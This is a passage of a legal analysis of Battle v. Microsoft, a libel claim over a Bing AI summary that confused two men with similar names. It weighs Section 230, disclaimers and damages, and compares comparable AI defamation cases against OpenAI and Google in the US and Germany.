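Battle would also have to show that an outsider saw the summary after Microsoft had the relevant knowledge, since actual malice depends on what a publisher knew when it published the statement. Volokh's search probably meets this requirement, because he ran it around the time of the lawsuit.

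If Section 230 applies, it bars Battle's claim even if Microsoft was at fault. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted hoax advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained, AOL removed a post, and more appeared. The Fourth Circuit held AOL immune even though Zeran had notified it. Battle can use his complaints to prove fault only if the summary counts as Microsoft's own speech.

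### The notice on the summary

Volokh thinks Bing's notice that AI had generated the summary does not prevent liability. A user who accepts a warning may give up some of their own rights, but cannot give up the rights of the person the summary is about. A newspaper could not call someone a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. People who repeat a rumor can be liable even when they call it a rumor. Labeling something as fiction is different because the writer is then not making a factual claim, but Microsoft did not present Bing's biographies as fiction.

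The opposing argument is that warnings change how a reasonable reader understands the text. The judge in *Walters* gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight. Bing's notice was milder, at least in the part that Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner quotes, which does not say that the summary might be wrong. Some readers would take the notice's mention of multiple sources as a reason to trust the summary.

A warning could still reduce what Battle recovers. Law professor John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, agrees that disclaimers do not defeat liability outright. But he expects them to make judges and some juries skeptical that a false answer caused any real loss. An employer who ignored advice to check the sources and turned Battle down would be a less convincing witness to that loss.

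### What Battle could recover

The damages Battle can recover depend on the kind of fault he proves. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), if the case is about a matter of public concern, a private person who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. Actual injury includes damage to reputation, humiliation and mental suffering as well as lost money, but there must be evidence of it.

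Suppose a school cancelled a $20,000 training contract with Battle because an administrator had read the summary, and that Battle proved $10,000 in damages for distress. If Microsoft was negligent, he could recover $30,000. Money he lost by halting his own marketing would be harder to recover.

Without the cancelled contract, he would recover nothing in Arkansas, because that state requires proof of injury to reputation before it compensates distress. In Maryland he could still recover the $10,000, because the state's highest court held in *Hearst Corp. v. Hughes* (1983) that proven emotional distress can be enough.

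If Battle proved actual malice, he could recover for harm he could not document. Syfert's *Jacron Sales Co. v. Sindorf*, a page that tracks later citations of the 1976 decision, shows that Maryland opinions cite it for the rule that the law then presumes damages. The arbitrator could add a sum, say $100,000, for the likely effect on strangers who read the summary and never contacted Battle, bringing the total to $130,000. Battle would need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, a higher standard than for negligence, and the presumption would cover only what Bing displayed after Microsoft had the necessary knowledge.

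Punitive damages are harder still to win, because under *Le Marc's Management Corp. v. Valentin* (1998) a Maryland libel plaintiff must prove that the defendant actually knew the statement was false. Recklessness is not enough. Battle's demand for $25 million in actual damages is also far beyond this example. Reaching it would take 1,250 cancelled contracts of $20,000 each.

Battle may not have the witness he would need to recover even $30,000. Fitzhugh's friends testified that they had believed the story, and the Arkansas court accepted this as proof of damage even where the belief was brief. It also observed that strangers would have been less able to discover the mistake, and that Fitzhugh had no way of finding them to testify. Battle has the same difficulty finding strangers, and he has no testimony from friends to rely on. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against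 AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, Volokh suggests demanding the company's search logs as a partial solution, though the logs would not show what readers thought of Battle afterward.

### Product liability and assault

The product liability counts face a separate problem because courts have been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* discusses *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected product liability and negligence claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly misidentified deadly species. Quinn Emanuel notes that claims about the design of online systems have sometimes gone forward. But strict liability for a false biography would also let Battle avoid proving the fault that *Gertz* requires in libel cases like his.

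The assault count is weaker, because Battle feared what other people might do to him later, not immediate contact by Microsoft.

### The cost of liability

Volokh gives the main objection to his own theory in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. AI companies would have to defend against weak claims as well as strong ones, and juries might misjudge which designs were feasible. Large companies could absorb the cost, but new competitors might not. The safest response would be to provide less information about real people, so users would lose accurate information too. Volokh therefore considers whether courts should rule out negligence claims against AI companies for harm to reputation, which he calls a hard question. Goldberg is more worried that people will get too little protection, given the technology industry's political influence and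 the difficulty of proving damages.

The objection is strongest against negligent design claims, which could put any summary about anyone before a jury. It is weaker against a duty to act on specific complaints, because Microsoft would only have to respond to documented complaints about confusion between people with similar names, not foresee every case. AI companies already filter their output for other purposes.

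The Fourth Circuit warned in *Zeran* that services facing liability after a complaint would tend to remove the material whether or not it was defamatory. A person with a real conviction could then hide it by complaining. That risk was small in Battle's case because Microsoft could have kept the conviction out of summaries about The Aerospace Professor while leaving Jeffrey Leon Battle's record in the search results.

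## What courts have decided in comparable cases

Since Battle sued Microsoft, judges in Georgia, Delaware, Illinois and Munich have ruled in cases about other false statements by AI systems. Of the American cases, only *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia, has been decided on evidence. In Delaware and Illinois, Google asked judges to dismiss the lawsuits at the outset. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion can then gather evidence but may still lose, as Mark Walters did.

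### Walters v. OpenAI

Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT responded with the false claim that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group.

OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss. A federal court denied the second and sent the case back to Georgia state court, where a judge denied the third on January 11, 2024, according to a later filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). The court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is a single paragraph without reasons. Sixteen months later, the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment.

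The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Quinn Emanuel lists the facts behind that conclusion: ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output, and Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and soon recognized the answer as fabricated. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that Riehl testified he had not believed the answer even at first, and that he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) treats the warnings and Riehl's disbelief as the main grounds for the decision.

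Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been negligent. The court classed him as a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone prominent in a particular public debate, so he had to prove actual malice as well. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. The court found he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. It also found that he could not recover damages.

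Much of this reasoning would not apply to Battle's case. A person looking up a businessman on Bing does not usually have the court file, and the quoted part of Bing's notice did not warn of errors. Battle had also complained about the specific falsehood, so he would not have to rely on Microsoft's general knowledge that its software makes mistakes. But the only well-documented outside reader of the Bing summary, Volokh, did not believe it either, and no published evidence shows that Battle lost a customer or job. Microsoft would therefore have reason to cite *Walters*, though a Georgia trial court's decision does not bind a judge or arbitrator in Maryland.

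### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements its AI products made between August 14 and October 17 that year. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the software invented the accusations and the sources it cited for them.

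Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google responded that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone the statements misled. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied Google's entire motion to dismiss in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the 22 statements. Starbuck described two unnamed people who had approached him about false claims from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI's own output put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was relying on software he accused of routinely getting facts wrong. Adams accepted the allegation for now because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible. The figure is still poor evidence, since a chatbot can generate an exact-looking number without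 access to the company's records.

Adams also declined to follow *Walters* on whether a reader must have believed the statement. In Delaware, a plaintiff only has to show that a reader would understand its defamatory meaning. Under that rule, Volokh's disbelief would not defeat Battle's claim, although it would do little to support Battle's case for damages.

The opinion's discussion of notice is the most useful part for Battle. Starbuck had complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and had exchanged emails with an employee who later resigned. He then wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Google objected that the complaint did not describe the letters' contents and that lawyers were not responsible for the AI's output. Adams answered that the letters might have identified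 the same falsehoods and reached the responsible staff. She would not assume that the legal department had no role, since managing an AI product is a team effort.

Battle can describe his warnings in more detail than Starbuck can. He had told Microsoft about the error he later sued over, while Adams did not know whether Starbuck's letters mentioned any of the 22 statements. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that someone responsible for the output acted with actual malice.

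Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage because she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. She also found Starbuck's account of his distress, including fear of an attack on his family, sufficient for now. Battle alleged similar fears.

The decision does not resolve the largest legal questions, because Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory and did not raise Section 230. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Federal courts, including the one in Maryland where Battle sued, require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible.

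### Keene v. Google

*Keene v. Google*, in federal court in Illinois, is probably the closest American parallel to Battle's case. James Keene is an author and television producer who calls himself a former FBI operative. In the 1990s, while in prison for a drug offense, he agreed to befriend the suspected serial killer Larry Hall and get information about his crimes in exchange for early release. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatizes the story.

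The false statements came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. According to the complaint, an Overview in May 2025 stated that Keene was serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia. Google later stated that he was serving life for the murders of three women. Keene says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. In June 2026, another Overview placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina. These details come from *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI litigation.

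Google's software seems to have attributed to Keene the sentence of Hall, the man he informed on. Hall is serving life without parole, and the federal prison system has held him at Butner. The link to Hall is an inference, because Bot Mutiny's article does not mention him and no court has found how the error arose. The murder claim does not quite fit Hall, because his life sentence is for kidnapping. The Bing summary was inaccurate in a similar way, because it described Jeffrey Leon Battle's one offense as two.

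If the inference is right, the two search engines confused people for different reasons. Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle are unconnected but have nearly the same name. Keene and Hall have different names but appear together in accounts of the same events, so a page about Keene is likely to discuss Hall's prison sentence. If the software separates a passage such as "he is serving life" from the rest of the page, it could become unclear who "he" is. Comparing middle names and spellings might have prevented the error about Battle, but to prevent the one about Keene, the software would have had to work out which man each "he" referred to.

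Keene sued in an Illinois state court, and the case moved to federal court in September 2025. Google argued that AI Overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact. In a January 2026 brief, it added that ordinary users would not take them as fact because of the accompanying disclaimers, according to the Mealey's legal news report *Google* (2026).

Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the claim proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, which he could not settle on a motion to dismiss. That reason is narrow, because even if Google later proves that every Overview carried its warning that AI "may include mistakes", the court will still have to decide whether such a warning changes how a reasonable person reads a statement about a life sentence. Bing's notice raises a similar question.

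It is less clear what Durkin dismissed. Keene says in his new complaint that the court dismissed one exhibit to the original, and that he has left out the related allegations. Bot Mutiny could not confirm what that exhibit covered. The new complaint still includes a statement from June 27, 2025.

Keene faces a higher burden than Battle probably would, because the court has treated him as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. But he may have better evidence of notice. He says he alerted Google twice in late May 2025 and again after June 27, and that the company privately apologized for what it called an unknown error by its AI platform. Such an apology would mean that someone at Google had read a complaint and accepted that the output was wrong. Battle has no apology, only generic acknowledgments and the temporary removals.

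An apology cannot show what Google knew before it received the complaint, so the later statements matter most. Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, added four Overviews from June to September of that year. The one about Butner helps him most because it repeated the statement about a life sentence more than a year after his first complaint. Keene would still need to connect the apology to people responsible for the Overviews, and Google could argue that it had tried and failed to correct the error.

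The other additions are harder for Keene to use. They called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and described a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies selling guns, facing weapons charges or being a kingpin. But he did go to prison for a drug offense, and under American law a statement with small inaccuracies isn't libelous if its substance is true. Google could argue that "kingpin" only exaggerates a real conviction. The gun allegations would be harder to dismiss as a small inaccuracy, since they accuse Keene of a different crime.

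The amended complaint also names people who, Keene says, saw the same or similar results. If they testify, he will have the outside readers that Battle largely lacks, although they may not have believed the results or acted on them. The amount he wants is unclear. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page but "$250.000.000", which appears to mean $250 million, in a later paragraph. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

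Durkin's ruling carries somewhat more weight for Battle than the Delaware decision because it comes from a federal court, which applies a stricter pleading standard. It does not bind Maryland judges or establish that Google libeled Keene.

### The Munich judgment

In Germany, the Munich Regional Court went further than any of these American judges by holding Google directly responsible for a false AI Overview about two publishing companies. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* dates the ruling to May 28, 2026. According to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, the Overview linked the publishers to a warning notice about a different company, which was suspected of illegal practices. As in Battle's case, the summary attached someone else's alleged wrongdoing to the wrong name.

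Google relied on German case law and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which protect a search engine when it passively lists other people's content. Under those rules, the search engine becomes liable only if someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act. Google said it had not adopted the outside material in the Overview as its own.

The court disagreed. It called the Overviews "independent, new, and substantive statements" that combined and rewrote information from elsewhere, as *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports. The pages the Overview cited did not support its statements about the publishers. The court also rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answer themselves. It held that free speech protections did not apply, because an algorithm had produced the statements, according to the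 trade magazine Security Management.

The Munich ruling's reasoning about authorship is close to Volokh's view of Section 230, but the rest of the law is quite different. In Germany, a person seeking an order to stop a false statement generally does not have to prove the speaker was at fault, whereas an American libel plaintiff seeking damages does. The US Constitution also limits both damages and orders restricting speech. The ruling therefore supports Battle's argument that a merged summary is the search engine's own statement, but it does not show whether he could recover $25 million.

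The ruling is also provisional. The court granted a preliminary injunction, backed by fines of up to $285,000, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting it. The court ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the costs and each publisher 10 percent, which suggests that the publishers did not get everything they asked for.

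An earlier German case ended differently. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court dismissed a competition law claim by plastic surgeons because it found that the AI Overview they objected to was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land. The judges added that an objectively incorrect Overview could break competition law. The Bing paragraph differs from the Frankfurt Overview because it is false even when read in full.

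### Suits with evidence of lost business

Other plaintiffs have begun to allege lost business, which the published accounts of Battle's case do not mention. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company whose legal name is LTL LED, sued Google in March 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, and it wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether Google was liable.

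In *Murray v. Alphabet*, the plaintiff says that Google's AI falsely accused him of sex crimes and that people believed it. *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, a reposted article by Volokh, quotes the complaint as alleging that at least two house cleaners stopped working for him after their mother learned of the accusations. She allegedly told people around town that he was a sex offender. He also says he lost clients and contracts. If witnesses confirm this, the case will be very different from *Walters*, in which the only reader was a skeptical journalist.

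In some disputes, the AI's statements are closer to their sources. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X in 2026 over AI statements that a federal court had found he committed securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register an offering. He settled the SEC's case without admitting wrongdoing. A judge would have to decide how much the difference between the ruling and the AI statements harmed his reputation. The difference is much larger for Battle, whom nobody had accused of anything. By Volokh's count, the two Grybniak suits were the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts, so there are few rulings to compare.

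### Battle beside the decided motions

The table compares Battle's case with the three American cases in which a judge has ruled on a libel claim. Except in *Walters*, the entries on notice, readers and losses mainly reflect the plaintiffs' allegations. Starbuck and Keene can continue their lawsuits, but neither has proved that Google is liable.

| | Battle v. Microsoft | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Keene v. Google |
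|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff's status** | Undecided, probably a private person | Limited-purpose public figure | Public figure, by agreement for the motion | Limited public figure |
| **Notice to the company** | Online report, emails and an attorney's letter | No evidence of notice before the answer | Posts on X and two letters to the legal department | Several complaints and an alleged private apology |
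| **Disclaimer** | Notice that AI wrote the summary, with links to sources | Warnings in the chat and the terms, which helped OpenAI win | Judge left the issue for later | Parties dispute whether one appeared |
| **Evidence of readers** | Volokh, who recognized the error | One journalist, who did not believe the answer | Two unnamed people, and a chatbot's figure of 2.8 million users | Named people who allegedly saw the same or similar results |
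| **Evidence of losses** | Alleged distress and halted marketing, but no identified lost customer | No recoverable damages | Alleged distress and fear of attack | Claims for general and special damages, still unproven |
| **Outcome** | Judge ordered arbitration in October 2024, with no public result | Court gave OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025 | Judge denied Google's motion to dismiss in July 2026 | Judge let part of the claim proceed in September 2026 |
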